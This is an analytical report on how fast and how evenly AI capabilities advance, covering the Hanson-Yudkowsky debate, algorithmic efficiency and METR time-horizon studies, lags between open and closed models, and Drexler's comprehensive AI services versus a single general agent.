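They also found much larger differences between fields when they counted citations over three years instead of ten. This complicates Hanson's test, which is most interesting for recent papers. The closest field to AI in the 2008 study is "Computer Science, Cybernetics", with 704 papers from 1999 and a σ² of exactly 1.3. That fits Hanson's expectation, but the papers are too old to settle anything about deep learning.

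My main doubt about the test would remain even with perfect data.

Academics everywhere may hand out citations in much the same way, whatever the true sizes of the discoveries. Hanson considered a version of this objection, in which a paper's citations depend on its rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. He thought that would be surprising, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant. Some readers of his post added that companies have strong reasons to keep their best work secret, so the largest advances might have no citations at all.

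### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Another reader gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Its builders made many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion on its own, and then suddenly had a weapon with a yield of 22 kilotons of TNT. If a technology doesn't work until every part is in place, a series of small advances in knowledge can lead to a very large jump in results.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from around half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to around twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there was a real physical threshold, but Grace also mentions the investment of around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong post,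 similarly points to the work of scaling up uranium and plutonium production. A commenter on the post disagreed, and objected to choosing time windows and metrics to make history fit a pattern.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a simpler case. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the required distance of about 1,600 miles. Once one could, the record speed for crossing the ocean rose to about four times that of the fastest liners, because it reflected all those years of gains at once. Grace thinks that anyone watching the trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted a similar jump with intercontinental missiles.

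Several crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic when John Alcock and Arthur Brown succeeded. A threshold can make progress sudden without giving one team a lasting advantage, as long as others are close behind. If AI has such a threshold, perhaps at the point where it can do AI research without people, Hanson's scenario depends on how many developers are near it when the first one crosses.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at how often technologies jump. The researchers collected 21 cases that seemed likely to include sudden progress and examined 38 related trends. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

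Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. Many of these jumps were in trends too unclear to establish what progress had been expected. Ten events clearly produced jumps of over a century, and on average such jumps made up 14% of the total progress in a trend. Since the researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, the typical figure for technology is probably lower.

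Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The absence of a jump in that second trend is weak evidence, because there were only two years of earlier results for comparison.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically (with the growth rate itself rising), as naval records suggest. AI trends that have recently sped up present the same problem.

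### Where gains in AI efficiency came from

Researchers often measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote an earlier review in which Grace found that improvements in areas including chess, Go and physics simulation were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years. For language models, a widely used estimate is that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of that gain may have come from a single change rather than many small discoveries.

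In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

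They then compared designs at several sizes. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with the amount of compute used. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. The many smaller changes contributed a factor of 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two large changes together account for 88%.

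Progress in algorithms is much lumpier than the citation data would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that it has been "more punctuated" than smooth trends imply, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. They explain that it looked smooth because the compute in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year, and each increase made an existing design more beneficial. The efficiency of a series of modern models would appear to rise by 63% a year if measured against LSTMs, but not at all if measured against ordinary Transformers.

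The estimate has some large uncertainties. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the result for 2023 depends heavily on how the LSTM's performance changes with scale. The study also stops before the rise of reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and reward. Its total differs from the 22,000 estimate by a factor of 6.5, and this gap could come from better data or from many small changes that the study didn't test.

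In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The data gains came from wider collection and better filtering of web text, which resembles the steady accumulation that Hanson describes.

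The two studies conflict less than they may seem to. Patel and Han's earliest recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their measurements begin after the largest change. They also warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that much of the work on model design was meant to make larger training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that most software progress may come from better data and a few changes that help mainly at large scale.

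These results make a sudden leap by a small team less likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if new algorithms mainly help at large scales, even a large improvement in them will have limited effect until compute increases. But large developers already have that compute, so an idea that does little in a small experiment could help them a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues point out that smaller developers might not even be able to tell that such an idea works.

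### The time horizon trend

Efficiency is only an input, and it is a poor guide to which tasks AI can do. The best-known measure of what AI can do is the time horizon, which expresses the length of tasks a model can complete in terms of how long they take skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

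METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

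Individual models have each contributed a fairly small part of this rise. In METR's January figures, the record went from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 with o3, 214 with GPT-5 and 320 with Claude Opus 4.5, each about one and a half to two times the last. Greenblatt (2025) had thought much faster progress was possible in 2025 because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he found that progress had sped up somewhat, but without "any very large jumps".

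Public releases can also make progress look more uneven than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and little change in pace otherwise. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress looks more like a general acceleration, which METR attributes largely to AI's help with research.

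However, a smooth average can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third and always failed on another third. If different tasks move from failure to success at different times, the average rises smoothly even when each change is abrupt. An employer who needs one specific task done may see AI go suddenly from failing at it to succeeding.

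A doubling of the time horizon also isn't always the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, which makes it hard to say whether any model was a big leap or a small increment.

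The speed of the trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

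Performance at work is a good deal lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. In November, the best public models reached a 27-hour horizon on METR's newer tasks, but the gap is a good reason to doubt that this means an AI can do 27 hours of ordinary office work. The gap isn't evidence that AI advances in large steps.

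### Smooth progress and Hanson's century

Hanson estimated that human-level AI was a century or more away partly because he expected AI to advance in many small steps, but that expectation alone does not imply a timeline that long.

Suppose AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it is very unlikely to arrive next year, and the total time might vary by only about 10%. Progress in many small steps narrows the range of dates around an estimate, but the estimate itself has to be based on other evidence.

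Hanson based his estimate on how far experienced researchers thought their fields had come, and assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. If a field has covered a tenth of the distance in 20 years, it has another 180 years to go. He trusted this method more than researchers' direct forecasts, which tended to be around 40 or 50 years, because those forecasts changed a lot with the wording of the question.

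The assumption of a steady pace is the part that has clearly failed. If progress keeps doubling, going from 1% of a target to all of it takes fewer than seven doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about two years, whereas at a steady pace the remaining 99% would take 99 times as long as the first 1% did. The time horizon doesn't measure the distance to human-level AI, so this calculation doesn't give a new date. But it shows how far off a straight-line forecast can be even without any single large advance.

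The researchers' estimates of how much work remained may also have been wrong. Hanson expected people who had worked on many separate problems to judge this best, which made sense when each problem needed its own methods. Large trained models have since improved at many of those problems together, so experience of solving them one at a time was probably a poor guide.

Hanson also expected low lumpiness to provide plenty of warning, but the evidence for this is mixed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that extended METR's trend from a record of about five hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's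 figure of 27 hours was fairly close to her original forecast, though it was measured on newer and harder tasks. The trend did give warning, but people had months to act on it rather than the decades Hanson had expected.

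## How fast capability spreads from leaders to followers

Hanson expected rivals to copy or trade for most advances, but a multipolar outcome also depends on how soon they do it. Researchers measure this delay as a capability lag, the time a follower takes to match a level the leader has already reached. In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) three to ten months behind the best closed ones.

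### How an advance reaches other developers

Capability spreads most easily through publication. Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper, which let every other developer use it. But a small developer may gain nothing from a published improvement that helps only at large scale, and companies can leave their best methods out of their papers.

Employees who change jobs take some of those methods with them. In 2023, researchers from Meta's AI laboratory helped found the French company Mistral. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* calls their departure an exodus. That September, Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters. It scores 111 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Meta's Llama 2, released two months earlier, scores 105 with 13 billion parameters and 113 with 70 billion. New employees can't bring chips or datasets,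 though, and much of the skill needed for a large training run is spread across a team.

Standard architectures make copying easier, because an improvement to one model often works in another with little change. Kimi K2.5, from DeepSeek's Chinese rival Moonshot, set a new record for open-weight models in January 2026, and *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* describes it as a DeepSeek-like model. However, copying a model's design doesn't provide its training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company with few users can't easily reproduce.

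A follower can also send a stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Hobbyists were doing this with GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA models by 2023. Distillation can't begin until the follower has access to the stronger model, and the leader can make it harder by blocking accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

Releasing a model's weights spreads capability most completely, because recipients get the whole trained model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights for July 27, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that releasing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's computers and help it compete with American companies.

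Hardware is the main obstacle for users of open-weight models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. Smaller models eventually reach the same level. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. But users can't work out from the weights how to train the next model, which the developer may decide not to release.

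Followers can also rediscover an advance. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores 130 days later. Rivals who know that something works have a better idea of where to look, although they still need enough compute to try the ideas that fail. It is hard to say how much of R1 was rediscovery, because DeepSeek's researchers could also read other people's papers and query OpenAI's models.

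### The 2008 dispute about sharing

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected AI projects to share very little. Their designs were so different in 2008 that he found it hard to imagine any two systems trading what they had learned. He thought even two AIs with the same design would have trouble, because if they learned about apples separately, their thoughts about apples would be "effectively written in a different language". He also expected improvements to stay local, because an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system built differently.

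Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then converge, as people find out what works and standards make the popular approach hard to leave. He mentioned steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail as styles that lost. He expected sharing to become much easier once AI designs had converged.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, scored the predictions in the debate's texts from 2008 to 2013 that later events had tested. For each prediction, it compared how much the outcome would have surprised a reader who held each man's view.

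Yudkowsky was more accurate than Hanson about Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts and logical rules by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, but modern AI systems don't need it. This counts somewhat against Hanson's later scenario, because Cyc was a nearly pure example of steady accumulation. Yudkowsky was also more accurate about whether AI would arrive before brain emulations. The review gave that result little weight, since Hanson had thought emulations only marginally more likely to come first and both men were very unsure about dates.

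Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about whether AI systems could share learned content, whether one project's improvements would help others, and how much compute mattered. Developers had converged on neural networks, and mostly on Transformers. They could attach a vision model to a language model fairly easily, and a better Transformer helped with speech and images as well as text. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months, and the review attributes most of the improvement to this growth.

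The review concluded that Hanson's record was a little better overall. It did not clearly settle how much accumulated human knowledge matters compared with a good architecture, or whether Yudkowsky had predicted that simple designs would work across many subjects.

Several commenters objected to the scores on sharing. One thought that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge, and that developers mostly trained each new model from scratch. Another replied that researchers had combined language models by averaging their weights, but this requires models with the same starting point and early training. Another objection was that Yudkowsky's argument applies to the program encoded in a network's weights, not to the Transformer design. On this reading his prediction was correct, because a training update that improves one network is useless to another.

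Commenters also disputed the score for compute. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have made faster progress with the Transformer paper than with a shipment of modern chips. Another comment compared a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2020 with a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute per training run. A commenter who kept a separate score gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, but favoured Hanson on compute, heavy investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world.

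Developers still don't routinely merge separately trained models. What one model has learned mostly reaches others as ordinary text, either in training data or in written instructions such as the guide that Bun's agents followed. The Transformer accounts for a large share of the gains in training efficiency, which supports Yudkowsky's case for algorithms, but a project on a desktop computer would have seen little of that benefit.

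Hanson's side of the dispute has held up better on the point that matters for a multipolar future, because companies have learned from one another even when their networks could not. His argument is less reassuring about an improvement that exists only in one company's weights, since it can stay there until the company releases the model or lets others query it.

### What the measured lags show

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch compared the dates when closed and open models reached the same scores on its index. The gap varied considerably and fell to zero in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

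For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The choice of rule shifted the estimate by more than the apparent change since October, and the two studies used different methods, so together they are weak evidence that the gap grew.

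*How far behind are open models?*, another 2026 analysis, used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are unpublished. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5% of the score, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each one to when an open model did. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

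Some of the difference from Epoch's figure comes from the method. Suppose three closed models reach 20% on a test in July, 25% in September and 30% in November, and an open model scores 30% the following April. The open model has matched the score closed models reached five months earlier. But the threshold method records gaps of nine, seven and five months, an average of seven, because it counts how long open models took to reach each threshold after closed models did.

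This can't explain why the private lag was nearly twice the public one, since the analysis treated both the same way. The most likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily towards public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. The private figure could also be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also funded one private benchmark, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. On the other hand, all developers practise on tasks that resemble benchmarks, and the analysis includes speculation that the gap in real work is even larger.

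A change to one widely used index shows how much the choice of tests can affect the measured gap between leaders and followers. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on October 23 that Moonshot's new model had scored 55 on the index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, introduced a version with 60% of its weight on tests with private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46. Not all of the extra gap is due to privacy, because the new version also had harder tests and different subjects.

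Lags in cyber capability are relatively long. Epoch AI's list of studies includes a finding from October 16, 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a February model on narrow tasks but only a November 2025 model on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months, so by its measure the gap was narrowing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

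The most recent overall comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated December 3, which uses a new Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag grows until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and would have been 52 on October 23, when Moonshot started selling access. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

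Raschka's date tests a forecast from mid-2026. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) linearly extrapolated a shrinking gap on the older Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero that day. The threshold analysis, by contrast, found that the gap had been growing since January 2025. No overall trend seems clear. Interconnects suggests that followers keep catching up without overtaking because open models make existing tasks much cheaper, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

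These studies also leave out competition among the closed developers, which is much closer. On the October index, Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by one point. Even if open models stayed a year behind, the world could still be multipolar with a few nearly equal leaders, although far fewer people would control the most capable systems.

### Models that developers hold back

Public comparisons measure the lag between developers from the date outsiders can first test a model, but its developer may have had it for months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. AISI describes the jumps in cyber capability shown by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month as some of the largest it had observed. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities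 overhyped?*, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better it was at discovering them in practice.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, and Raschka measured Amazon Ergo's lag from that date. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as well as Fable 5 on his index, Anthropic had reached Ergo's level by April, and the lag was seven to eight months instead of six. The true lag would be longer still, because Anthropic must have finished training Mythos some time before announcing it.

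Withholding a model can also slow followers down, since they can't train on its answers or study its behavior, but they can still work on the same problem. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot launched K3 about ten weeks later. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above GPT-5.5, which had been available for less than three months, and below Fable 5. Those tests were general benchmarks, so they don't refute Amodei's estimate for cyber capabilities.

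Followers can have unreleased models too. The public figures understate the leader's advantage only if leaders hold models back for longer than followers do. Moonshot usually releases weights within two weeks of launch, which suggests that leaders often do hold models back for longer, but nobody outside the companies knows how long each one tests its models before launch.

### From months to capability

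A lag in months means more when progress is fast. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every d months, and the follower is now where the leader was L months ago. The leader has since gone through L/d doublings, so

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

The table applies this to METR's time horizon, using its original doubling time of seven months and its latest estimate of about 3.6.

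| Lag | Ratio with 7-month doubling | Ratio with 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

A leader's capability advantage can grow even when a follower's lag in months stays constant. When the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, a follower four months behind has to cut its lag to about two months to keep the same ratio between its capability and the leader's.

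These ratios are rough because the lags come from tests other than METR's. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* cites METR's result for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its time horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. A week before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, Epoch had published an average lag of only three months. At METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, a three-month lag gives a ratio of 1.6, while the lag on METR's own tasks gives 3.9. Cyber capability may also double at a different rate from general software work, so its seven-month lag doesn't necessarily mean a 3.9-fold advantage. A time horizon four times as long also doesn't make a company four times as rich or powerful.

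Many effects of AI also depend on whether a model is good enough for a particular job, however far ahead the leader is. A company that wants to automate routine paperwork may do just as well with a cheap model from six months ago. A model behind the leader may also be good enough for some cyberattacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

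## Many cooperating AI services or one general system

If several developers stay close to the frontier, each might build one system that does almost any job, or general ability might come from thousands of narrower systems that pass work to one another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any task people routinely do, and much early writing on AI risk assumed it would be a single agent. Hanson's accumulating software tools look more like the collection of narrower systems.

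### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described in detail how narrow systems could add up to general intelligence. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the result comprehensive AI services. Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, describes a service as an AI system that performs a limited task with limited time and resources.

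Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology, but its task is finished once it has translated the text it was given. Gathering money or computers for the long term would only waste effort. Drexler concludes that a system can be far better than people at a task without having any aims beyond it.

A fixed list of services would not be general, because new tasks would keep arising that it didn't cover. Drexler's solution is to include the development of new services among the services. Some systems would interpret a customer's request, ask for clarification and suggest designs. Others would build and test the new service, monitor it in use and upgrade it.

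He pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. Software represents each task and each service as a list of numbers, with similar ones close together, and sends each request to the nearest suitable service. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds. If a request falls in a gap, it goes to a development service, which trains something to fill the gap, so the first customer waits longer and pays more.

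Drexler argues that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up AI research, because they will do the same for human tasks in general, and the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks. By 2017, researchers were already using programs to search for better network designs and training algorithms. Each improvement goes into the next set of research tools, so the technology can improve itself without any single system rewriting itself.

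This process could be very fast. Drexler thought basic AI research could run with little human intervention, because a better algorithm has no effect on the world until someone applies it. His model therefore allows for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates enormously, but across a whole research system instead of inside one agent.

If customers can order any new ability from development services, a self-modifying agent offers them little extra. Drexler still expected people to build such agents unless someone prevented it, and he acknowledged that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents. He mainly claimed that very capable services would come first.

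One of his own arguments implies that large operators have an advantage. If a company pools what its machines learn, a thousand self-driving cars can gather a year of driving experience in under nine hours, and the company can spread the cost of training over all of them. A firm with ten cars can't compete. So there can be many narrow services even if very few firms own the data and training behind them.

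### Markets inside computers

Hanson traced Drexler's model to work from three decades earlier. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Drexler proposed running large computer systems as markets. They called the approach agoric, after the Greek word for marketplace.

Programmers were already dividing software into objects, self-contained pieces that other pieces can't tamper with. Miller and Drexler compared this to property rights and suggested adding prices. The owners of processors and storage would charge objects for using that hardware. Each object would pass its costs on to whichever object or person it served, and could add a royalty for the programmer who wrote it. An object would then need only a simple rule, which is to do a job when the price it can get exceeds the cost of the inputs. A companion paper in Agoric's collection describes auctions for processor time and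 storage space.

They also wanted to change how people pay for software. Suppose a simple program uses five sophisticated ones as components. If each component's owner charges for a copy, the simple program has to cost at least as much as all five together, even for someone who needs it only once. Charging for each use instead would let occasional users pay very little and give programmers a reason to write reusable parts.

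Miller and Drexler thought a market of this kind could be intelligent as a whole. The computer industry solves problems that no individual could, although it has no will of its own and its members have different goals. Drexler's later model applies the same idea to AI.

Miller and Drexler expected small software objects to group together into the equivalent of firms, with central direction inside and trade outside. The reason is one the economist Ronald Coase gave in 1937 for why firms exist: using a market has costs, such as finding suppliers, negotiating and keeping accounts. If a transaction between two programs costs a tenth of a cent, it adds 10% to a one-cent job but only 0.1% to a one-dollar job.

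Part of this vision has come true. It included protecting software from copying by keeping it on a few secure machines and selling its services over a network, which is how developers of closed AI models now operate. But it also included many small programs that would keep their specialised knowledge private and sell one another services based on it, whereas the main sellers today are a few companies with very general models.

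### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply similar reasoning to AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general alone.

The hypothesis starts from the premise that AI abilities are uneven. A model may reason at PhD level on one problem and fail at a trivial one. Developers also give agents different tools and harnesses, and a harness that helps an agent in one field may hurt it in others. These differences produce a population of agents with complementary skills.

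When one of these agents receives a job beyond its skill, it can pass the job to an agent with the right skill or tools. If no single agent can do the job, several can divide it further or work on it together. Someone may design a router, a program that decides which agent gets each task, or agents may find each other through directories and pay for help.

None of this works unless the agents can communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to two shared standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which let agents discover and combine skills. They think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

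Cost gives businesses a reason to use the network. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so many firms choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a firm tries a specialist first and uses the general model only when the specialist fails. This saves money when

specialist's price + cost of routing and checking < specialist's success rate × general model's price

If the general model costs $1.00 per task, the specialist $0.10, and routing and checking $0.05, a specialist that succeeds 80% of the time and passes its failures to the general model brings the average cost down to $0.35. But if the general model's price falls to $0.15, the same arrangement costs $0.18, which is more than the general model alone, and the firm should stop using the specialist. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even when general models become much cheaper.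 They may, but a slight price difference can easily be less than the cost of routing.

Their main example is a financial report, which four agents produce together:

- Agent A takes the request and plans the work.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
- Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
- Agent D runs code to analyse trends in the figures.

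Agent A then combines the results into a summary. No agent in the group could have produced the report alone.

The example explains the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A leading model in 2026 can do all four jobs if it has a search tool and somewhere to run code. The agents in the example may differ only because someone gave each a different tool. The evidence would be stronger if the missing skill were hard to add to any single agent.

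### Why nobody might notice its arrival

A developer can test a single model before releasing it and find out roughly how general it is, but a patchwork of agents has no release date before which to test it. It could become general gradually as agents join and skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks, possibly without any change to the agents themselves.

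People may also be part of the network. A group of agents could hire a specialist to answer a narrow question, or someone to do physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents alone set the objectives and coordinated the work. The distinction matters because almost any system looks general if a capable person can fill every gap.

One proposal is to watch for networks of AI agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Monitors would track the difficulty of the tasks that the best groups of agents complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map which agents exchange information, looking for stable, closely connected clusters that might act as "intelligence cores". If the shift from separate services to a general system is continuous,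 the trend in these measures will be more useful than any single threshold.

Such monitoring would be difficult in a competitive economy. The agents may belong to hundreds of firms that treat their exchanges as confidential, and someone would have to test each agent separately to establish that the group can do more than any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets with audits and reputations for agents, which would make some of this information available.

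A patchwork of agents isn't necessarily a slow route to AGI, because the speed of the change also depends on adoption. The network stays sparse if connecting agents to a business remains expensive, but if standards make connecting them nearly free, it could become complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

### The case for one general system

Shah accepted that services would probably come before a general agent, but expected the agent to be better at most tasks once someone could build it. He based this on the record of end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to final result. Engineers used to divide problems such as image recognition into stages and design each stage by hand. End-to-end training replaced much of this work in vision and language, and Shah thought the same was happening in robotics.

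In his report, Drexler responded to this by asking what it would mean to train one system end to end on driving, conversation and AI research, when networks in 2017 struggled to transfer skills between similar video games. He also argued that broad competence requires components with experience from other settings. For example, children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a car trained only on roads may handle them badly.

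Drexler was right that knowledge from other settings helps. But developers learned to put that knowledge into one network by training it on an enormous range of text and other data, then adapting it to particular uses. This removes much of the difficulty he saw in training a single system for very different tasks.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised several further objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that many tasks don't divide into parts. To write the post, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would understand an idea while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an advanced AI might have modules, but argued that modules shaped freely by training would outperform those with roles people can specify or understand. He compared the freely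 shaped modules to the lobes of a brain, which do useful work without performing separate named tasks.

Ngo also argued that services needing similar abilities will tend to merge. A lawyer, a manager and a scientist all use memory, language and planning, so training each ability once is more efficient than training it separately for every profession. If the merged system can also learn new tasks quickly, it is the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary.

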